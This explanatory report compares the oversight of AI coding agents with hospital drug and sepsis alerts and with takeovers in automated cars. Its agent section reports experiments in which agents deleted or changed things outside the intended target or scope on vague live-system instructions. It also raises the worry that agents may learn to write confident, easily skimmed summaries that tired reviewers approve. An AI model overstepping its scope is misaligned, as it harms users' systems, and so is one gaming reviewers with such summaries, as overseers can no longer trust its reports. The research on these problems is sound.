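If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they stopped Claude to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns. Many of the other interruptions had little to do with catching errors.

The interruption rate includes interruptions that come after the time budget has run out, and it leaves out problems the user never notices. Suppose two people each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and the agent goes wrong in 60 of each person's turns. If one person stops the agent in time in 50 of those 60 turns and the other does so in 10, both have an interruption rate of 9%, but their shares handled in time are 83% and 17%.

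A rise or fall in interventions is equally hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news, and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but the counts alone are not enough to establish either.

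### When a question is well timed

An agent that stops to ask a question is escalating, which depends on the agent noticing that it lacks something. In Claude Code, Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask needlessly or at the wrong moment.

A question is well timed if the agent asks it after looking for the answer itself and before doing anything that depends on the answer. Asking everything at the start is too early, because many gaps become visible only during the work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect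 the database, but only 11% with just the written request.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much late clarification harms agents' performance. They removed information, such as the goal or the source of the data, from 84 task descriptions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, with separate figures for code repair and for short tasks using office and web tools.

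| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing, tool tasks | Data source missing, tool tasks | Goal missing, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool tasks, information about the goal helped little unless it arrived within the first action or two. In the code-repair tasks, even an answer given after 90% of the work raised success from 46% to 71%, which contradicts the conclusion in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can probably rewrite a faulty repair more easily than undo a series of tool calls. Each percentage is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

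The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which tasks lacked information and agents could ask for clarification. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but an agent that asks in only half of the sessions where information is missing may well be asking too little. All three models are now several generations old.

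A fixed percentage of the task is a poor deadline for a question. Reading files doesn't commit an agent to anything, so it can read for any length of time and still ask in time, as long as it asks before the first action that depends on the answer.

### Counting unnecessary and missing questions

To count both kinds of mistake, a tester needs tasks with known gaps. The two rates have different denominators:

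- unnecessary questions = questions that address no gap / all questions
- missing questions = gaps the agent never asks about / all gaps

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to play the human, and it answered only questions about a gap on their list. Converted to these two rates, their results were:

| Model | Unnecessary questions, databases | Missing questions, databases | Unnecessary questions, programming | Missing questions, programming |
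|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45% | 86% | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 77% | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 41% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 39% | 74% | 65% |

The models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when they were given all the information, and 5–39% when they had to ask for it. The count of unnecessary questions may be too high, because it includes sensible questions about things not on the list.

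Newer models can have the same weakness. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a method for choosing questions about code, found that GPT-5.5 missed 85% of the key questions when simply told to ask where necessary. With the method it missed 63%, but the share of unnecessary questions rose from 41% to 50%.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler count, which records only whether the agent asked at all in a run that called for a question. An agent that asks about the colour of a button therefore gets full credit, even if it needed to know which database to change. The rate of asking is even less informative. In tests of another training method, *CLEAT* (2026) found that agents with similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when a question was necessary.

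Trinh and colleagues combine the two rates in a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of useful questions and the share of gaps addressed. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%, so it can't do well by asking about everything. However, the score doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. Failing to ask before deleting a customer database is worse than asking many unnecessary questions about file names. The earlier test applies here too, weighing the user's time against the expected loss from guessing.

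Training can build in such a trade-off. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Considering only these two terms, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it had not trained on.

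### Vague instructions on live systems

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from July 2026 on what agents do when the instruction is unclear and nobody is watching. The experiments used 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches and rolling back a release, most of them modelled on documented incidents or the behaviour of real tools. Each task had 32 wordings, which made 2,208 instructions. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified its target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared production system (two levels). The clearest named a single target, while the vaguest used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several.

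The agents worked in isolated test environments with all confirmations switched off. After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state and checked whether the agent had changed anything other than the intended target or exceeded the intended scope.

| Agent and model | Asked a question | Acted correctly | Acted outside target or scope | Outside target or scope, among runs with action |
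|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

Across the five set-ups, agents went outside the target or scope in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's summary gives only the second range, without saying that it covers only runs in which agents acted. This makes the problem look about twice as common as it was.

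Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with DeepSeek were equally likely to overstep once they acted. Claude Code did less damage overall because it acted less often and asked more. Codex-5.1-mini, however, asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode and overstepped just as often. It also completed fewer tasks correctly in Codex, so many of the extra questions may have come in runs where it would otherwise have succeeded or stopped.

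How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 68% were correct when the target was exact, compared with 9% when it was vaguest. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% where it would affect a shared production system, though a person would normally want more questions in the second case. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target prompts a question because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user meant, whereas a warning about production gives it nothing obvious to ask about.

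These percentages show the limits of interruption, since a command that deletes the wrong branch may finish before anyone can react. They don't predict accidents at work, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague and used small or older models.

### Whether people can keep monitoring well

Anthropic concludes from its usage study that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. The company advises regulators against requiring people to approve each action, because it expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

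Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can stay in that position. They don't defend approving every action either, because they see approval fatigue as part of the problem. They argue that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. Someone who hands over the work practises it less, loses track of what the system is doing, and starts to rely on shortcuts, and so is badly prepared for the rare failure. Training may make this worse. If developers treat a tired person's approval as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

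The evidence for lasting decline is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent. In a more closely related study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its stated plan and that code which passed its tests was correct. The study shows that developers take these shortcuts, but not that they decline over months. Some of the complaints Mitchell and colleagues cite about supervising agents come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

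Anthropic's interruption figures don't refute the argument, because they don't measure how many errors users missed. It is somewhat concerning that, in Anthropic's data from business customers and developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would have to approve one or two actions in a task of 200, and could correct the rest afterwards.

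Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's | Experiments with AI decision aids, where such steps can reduce overreliance |
| Fewer and better-chosen decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and submits all its changes together | Design research and practitioners' advice |
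| Monitoring the reviewers | Managers plant errors and track review times | Studies of airport screening and of alert fatigue in clinics |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Research on lost skills and an editorial in a medical journal |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers change tasks or share long shifts | Experiments on sustained attention, and rest rules for flight crews |
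| Role design | Reviewers gain nothing from approving, and have no volume targets | A framework for effective oversight |

Friction and rest have the most direct experimental support, but the experiments didn't study people who supervise coding agents. People may also dislike systems that use friction to reduce their overreliance. For automatic checks before a person's review, Mitchell and colleagues cite only a website whose author is unknown. Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence for these checks. Planted errors can reveal that a reviewer has got worse, but they help only if somebody then changes the work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks review times can leave the window open for longer.

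They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

An experiment over several months could test both views. A company would randomly assign programmers to approve every action, to monitor and interrupt, or to approve only irreversible actions. It would plant errors throughout and record which ones each person stopped within the time budget. Everyone would also look for faults in code without AI at the beginning and end. If Anthropic is right, those who monitor will stop at least as many errors as those who approve everything, even at the end. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, catch rates and unaided skill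 will both fall over months of use, even among well-rested people. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test can't settle this, because it occurred within single sessions and may reflect only fatigue.

For each way of working, the experiment would need about 1,000 planted commands at the beginning and another 1,000 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 14% to 10% in the share of dangerous commands people stop. This assumes that people start out stopping as few as Anthropic's testers did. Few employers could run an experiment that large, but a company with as many users as Anthropic could.

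## Hospital alerts: drug warnings and sepsis predictions

Hospitals were sending automatic alerts to their staff long before coding agents existed, and researchers have compared many of these alerts with what happened to the patients. A drug warning appears while a doctor is writing a prescription, so the doctor can still change it, but a sepsis alert can appear at any time, including after the doctor has started treatment.

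### Drug warnings that doctors override

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of a blood thinner the patient already takes. Before the order goes through, the software warns that the combination may cause bleeding. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, such warnings often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. Doctors override up to 90% of these warnings. The paper attributes this to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

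*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction warnings for inpatients in 2020, or 92%. The most common reason, given in 33% of overrides, was that they would keep the prescription but monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27%, they said they would keep it but adjust the dose as recommended. If these responses count as compliance, the compliance rate rises from 8% to 63%, though a logged reason doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient.

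A reviewer has to read the patient's record to judge whether an override was appropriate, because that depends on whether the drug interaction was a real danger to this patient and whether the doctor dealt with it in another way. For example, a doctor might keep a patient on both a blood thinner and an antibiotic despite a warning. The log records an override either way, but the decision is sensible if the doctor also orders extra blood tests and may put the patient at risk if not.

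*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how alert fatigue can lead clinicians to override warnings out of habit. But it also cites evidence linking alert software to as much as 81% fewer medication errors in hospitals, so switching off all the warnings could do considerable harm.

### Choosing which warnings to remove

Doctors override some kinds of drug warnings less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. But the warnings averaged only about 470 a year, a light load for a group of doctors in many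 specialties.

Doctors accepted only 40% of warnings about patients who had taken such a painkiller before. By subtraction, they accepted 912 of the other 949 warnings, or 96%.

Hospitals could reduce the number of warnings by not sending them for patients who have already taken these drugs. In these data, this would have removed 60% of the warnings and cut the override rate from 37% to 4%. It would also have removed 567 warnings that doctors accepted, 38% of all accepted warnings. Some of those may have prevented harm, since a patient who tolerated ibuprofen for a week may not tolerate it for months.

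A shorter list of warnings would make the override rate look much better whether or not patients were safer. A trial of such a list should therefore count harmful drug reactions among all patients, including those whose warnings the hospital removed. A less drastic option is to interrupt doctors only for the most dangerous drug combinations and display the other warnings beside the prescription.

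### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout their stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

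*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At an alert threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged stays (its precision), so staff who examined each flagged patient once would have examined about eight for every one with sepsis.

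Even this overstates the model's usefulness, because most of the patients it caught had already received antibiotics in time. Only 183 had not, so staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. In an average week, the model flagged about 150 patients and might have sped up treatment for about four of them.

The number of evaluations needed to find one patient with sepsis also depends on how often staff respond to alerts. A patient's score can stay above the threshold for hours, and each new score may set off another alert. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes advice on medical safety, reports that staff who responded to every alert would have had to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

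Epic objected that the Michigan study had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the study's threshold already missed 67% of sepsis cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Epic itself had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The underlying problem was that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. On the same assumptions as before, its d′ was about 0.5, compared with 3.6 for the hypothetical detector of dangerous actions.

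Epic's own tests had given better results, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers criticises Epic for relying on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

The number of alerts could also change when the model had not. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A threshold that was manageable in January may therefore have produced more alerts than staff could handle in April.

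### Correct alerts that come too late

A sepsis alert can be correct but useless if it arrives an hour after a doctor has suspected sepsis, ordered tests and started antibiotics. It still counts as a hit if evaluators compare its timing only with when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that this was the usual order of events. They studied 77,582 stays at the same university's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can indicate severe illness) before the patient met the criteria.

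The researchers then calculated the first Epic model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
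| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's model did no better than chance before a clinician had acted. One reason is that it used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor's decision to treat an infection could raise the score. Another is that less information is available about a patient early in their stay. To separate these two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's.

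The model identified high-risk patients in 79% of cases, including patients flagged after they had met the criteria. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, mistakenly treats the 0.87 as this share.

### Measuring the lead over the clinician

The medical record doesn't show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, so researchers use the first order that suggests it:

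lead time over the clinician = time of the first order − time of the alert

Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 13:20 and antibiotics at 13:45. The alert arrives at 14:00, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:50. The alert comes 50 minutes before the patient meets the criteria but 40 minutes after the doctor ordered the lactate test, so its lead time over the clinician is −40 minutes.

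As with intervention times, a median leaves out the failures, in this case the patients the model missed. A share of all sepsis cases includes them:

share flagged usefully early = cases flagged long enough before the first order / all sepsis cases

The hospital has to decide what "long enough" means, for example an hour. If any lead time counts, the first Epic model's share at Michigan was 20%.

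The first order is an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis. A doctor may order a lactate test for another reason, which makes the alert look later than it was. The problem is more serious when clinicians can see the alerts. If an alert at 14:00 prompts a doctor to order antibiotics at 16:00, the calculated two-hour lead is actually the doctor's response time, so a slower doctor would make the model look better. Researchers can avoid this by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

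### The updated Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

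To make the four systems comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate per visit | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
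| Median lead over the clinician | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had a precision of only 7–14% at the same 60%. The new version's accuracy (AUROC) fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

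But better detection did not necessarily mean that a higher share of alerts were true. At Michigan, the old version caught 33% of sepsis cases in the 2021 study, with a false positive rate of 17%. The new version caught 60% at the same false positive rate, but precision rose only from 12% to 13%. Sepsis was rarer in the later group, at 4% of visits instead of 7%, which cancelled out most of the improvement. The two studies also defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

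The 60% leaves out some of the patients who most needed early treatment. Epic considers the new version unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The lead times are also less certain than they look, because clinicians could see the new version's alerts and may have placed some orders in response. Emory's short lead time could mean that the model alerted late or that staff acted quickly. At Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had almost no lead time.

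Dutta and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England, for almost six months in 2024. It flagged 21% of 198,494 visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. Its precision was 11%, so staff would have had to examine about nine flagged patients to find one case. No threshold produced a precision above 50%.

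The researchers conclude that the model didn't get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is true if the first sign of recognition is a blood culture or antibiotics. However, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Lactate orders matter as a sign of recognition because they were the first relevant order in 47% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Part of the drop may instead be because patients who need a lactate test are probably sicker and harder to tell apart than patients in general.

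The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The 11% is for Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research, which the hospital group had used to train the model. Precision was 7% under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 6% under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of patients to examine per case therefore ranges from 9 to 17.

### Repeated alerts and muting

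With the new version, the number of alerts per sepsis case is still much higher than the number of patients flagged per case. At Michigan, staff who examined each flagged patient once would find one case of sepsis for every eight patients. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis within the next 12 hours, they would need 35 evaluations per case. A hospital should use the count that matches how its staff work. Counting patients suits a nurse who adds a patient to a watch list after one alert, and counting alerts suits a doctor who receives a new message each time.

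*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals, which ran the new version silently and without adjusting it to their own patients. There were 6 false alerts for each true one and an AUROC of 0.86 when counted by patient, but 24 and an AUROC of 0.62 when counted by individual prediction, with sepsis having to follow within eight hours.

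The count by patient makes the model look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis usually leave the hospital sooner, so they have less time to trigger a false alert. The count by prediction also has a weakness, because it treats an alert nine hours before sepsis as false even though the alert may have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

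A simple way to reduce the number of alerts is to mute further ones about the same patient for several hours. In the study of four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute cut alerts substantially, but precision remained low. In the Boston-area data, Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, almost to chance. Alerts are most common just after a patient arrives, so the mute that follows an early false alert can block a true one a few hours later.

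A hospital could limit this damage by letting an alert override the mute if the patient's score rises sharply. It would have to test this rule on its own records, since the extra alerts could also be mostly false.

### TREWS and the value of a quick response

Clinicians responded much more often to TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins University, than to the Epic model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, from 2022, summarises its use at five hospitals, where it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

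One likely reason is that TREWS interrupted people less often. It raised alerts in at most 7% of visits, while the first Epic model flagged 18% of hospital stays at Michigan. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers made it wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. This probably removed many false alerts, but it also left less time for an early warning to help. The commentary credits the developers' close work with nurses and intensive-care doctors, but notes that the two systems differed in several other ways.

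TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's precision of 12%, because those clinicians had just seen an alert suggesting sepsis and automation bias may have influenced them. The Epic studies instead applied fixed criteria to the records.

A second study from 2022 examined whether responding quickly to alerts helped patients. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

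The researchers call this an association because nobody randomly assigned patients to an early or late response. Staff may confirm an alert sooner when sepsis is obvious, and obvious cases may have a different risk of death. An overworked team may be slow both to confirm the alert and to give other care. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and how their illness first appeared, but it is difficult to adjust for how much attention a team could give.

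An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts early. Another 1,000 are on short-staffed wards, where 17% die and staff confirm 40% early. Early confirmation has no effect on survival in this example, but 12.3% of the patients with early confirmation die, compared with 15.3% of the others, so early confirmation appears to reduce mortality by 19%.

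The study also compared quick responses with slow ones among patients who all had an alert, so it couldn't show what would have happened without TREWS.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Studies that compare hospitals with and without alerts are more relevant to that question. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The systems had no clear effect on how many patients went to intensive care.

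A before-and-after comparison can show such a reduction even if the alerts save no lives. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die before a hospital introduces alerts. Afterwards, staff look harder for sepsis and diagnose 25 more patients with mild cases who would have survived anyway. With 20 deaths among 125 patients, the death rate falls from 20% to 16%, a reduction of a fifth. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about a study that linked the first Epic model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. They know of no other study suggesting that Epic's model improves patients' outcomes. The 2026 study of four health systems did not measure the new version's effect on mortality.

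Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to real patients or their treatment. One was a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the difference had shrunk to about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but giving antibiotics sooner to a few patients in a hundred would have only a small effect on mortality. A trial of that effect should count deaths among all patients who arrive, because extra diagnoses of mild sepsis wouldn't change that number.

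These alerts can be worth clinicians' time despite their low precision. Suppose that 14% of sepsis patients die, the average in the meta-analysis, and that each hour of delay really does raise mortality by 4% in relative terms. Starting treatment two hours earlier then prevents about one death in 90 patients. If one flagged patient in ten gains those two hours, clinicians have to examine about 900 flagged patients to prevent one death. At ten minutes each, that is 150 hours of work, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile.

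The calculation assumes that clinicians examine every flagged patient. With 22 flagged patients a day, roughly the number at Michigan in 2019, they would prevent one death about every six weeks. If they responded to only 13% of the alerts, and were no more likely to respond to true alerts than to false ones, they would prevent one death about every ten months.

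## Automated driving: taking over the wheel and helping from a distance

A nurse can spend ten minutes on a sepsis alert, but a driver may have only seconds to take over when an automated car signals for help. Researchers have timed this handover in more than a hundred experiments. A driverless taxi has nobody to take the wheel, so it sends a request for advice to a remote worker and has to stay safe by itself until the answer arrives.

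### From the warning to stable control

Engineers grade driving automation in levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard.

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone at 110 km/h when the car detects that the lane markings end ahead. The times in this example are invented.

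| Time after the warning | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | The driver looks up from the phone |
| 1.0 seconds | The driver's eyes reach the road |
| 1.9 seconds | The driver has put the phone down and holds the wheel |
| 2.7 seconds | The driver has decided what to do and begins to steer |
| 8.0 seconds | The car is steady in its lane at a suitable speed |

Most studies define takeover time as ending when the driver first steers or brakes, which here is at 2.7 seconds. As with the clerk's 14 minutes, timing each step separately helps, because a louder warning makes the driver look up sooner, while a phone holder lets them get their hands on the wheel faster.

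*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no need to take over quickly.

The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more directly what lengthens the time.

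| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A visual warning alone, instead of a sound or vibration | +1.4 seconds |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| A device in the driver's hands | +1.3 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the warning | +1.2 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.5 seconds |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.3 seconds |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.0 seconds |

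The figures for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

Drivers who have more time to take over take longer, partly because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they act. A longer takeover time may therefore indicate a better takeover. Zhang and colleagues advise carmakers not to aim for a low average takeover time, and to give drivers more time by using longer-range sensors.

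The 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a real first request. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, and practice makes drivers about a second faster. Only five studies used a real car. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, just as the shop's mean response time left out the unanswered alert.

### Why the first touch of the wheel is a poor end point

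Many of the experiments count a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can turn the wheel that far with one jerk of the arm. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard.

Measures of takeover quality describe how the car moves after the driver takes control. One is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a car 40 metres behind a stopped lorry and moving at 20 metres per second has two seconds left. The minimum is the lowest value reached during the manoeuvre. Other measures are the strongest sideways or braking force and how far the car wanders within its lane.

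Suppose two drivers each have to take over from an automated system as their car approaches a stationary lorry. The first steers after 1.5 seconds and swerves in front of another car. The second checks the mirror, brakes gently after 3.5 seconds and stops well short of the lorry. The second driver does better on measures of takeover quality, despite the longer takeover time.

Researchers still have no standard set of measures for takeover quality, which makes their results hard to combine. A tester could at least record when the car's speed and lane position return to the range the same driver keeps in ordinary driving. That would time the whole handover, including the seconds when the driver holds the wheel but doesn't yet have the car under control.

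### Ten seconds for the driver, then the car stops

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The introduction to the amended text, reproduced by MarkLines, requires the system to handle all situations, including failures, while it is active. The driver can override it at any time.

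The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down and stopping by itself. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, but safety depends on the slowest drivers. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve typical of reaction times. About 3 drivers in 1,000 would then need more than 10 seconds. If holding a phone raised the average to 4 seconds and the standard deviation to 2.5, about 30 in 1,000 would need that long. Zhang and colleagues found that averages and standard deviations tend to rise together. They also warn that they can't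 determine a safe time budget from their data, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

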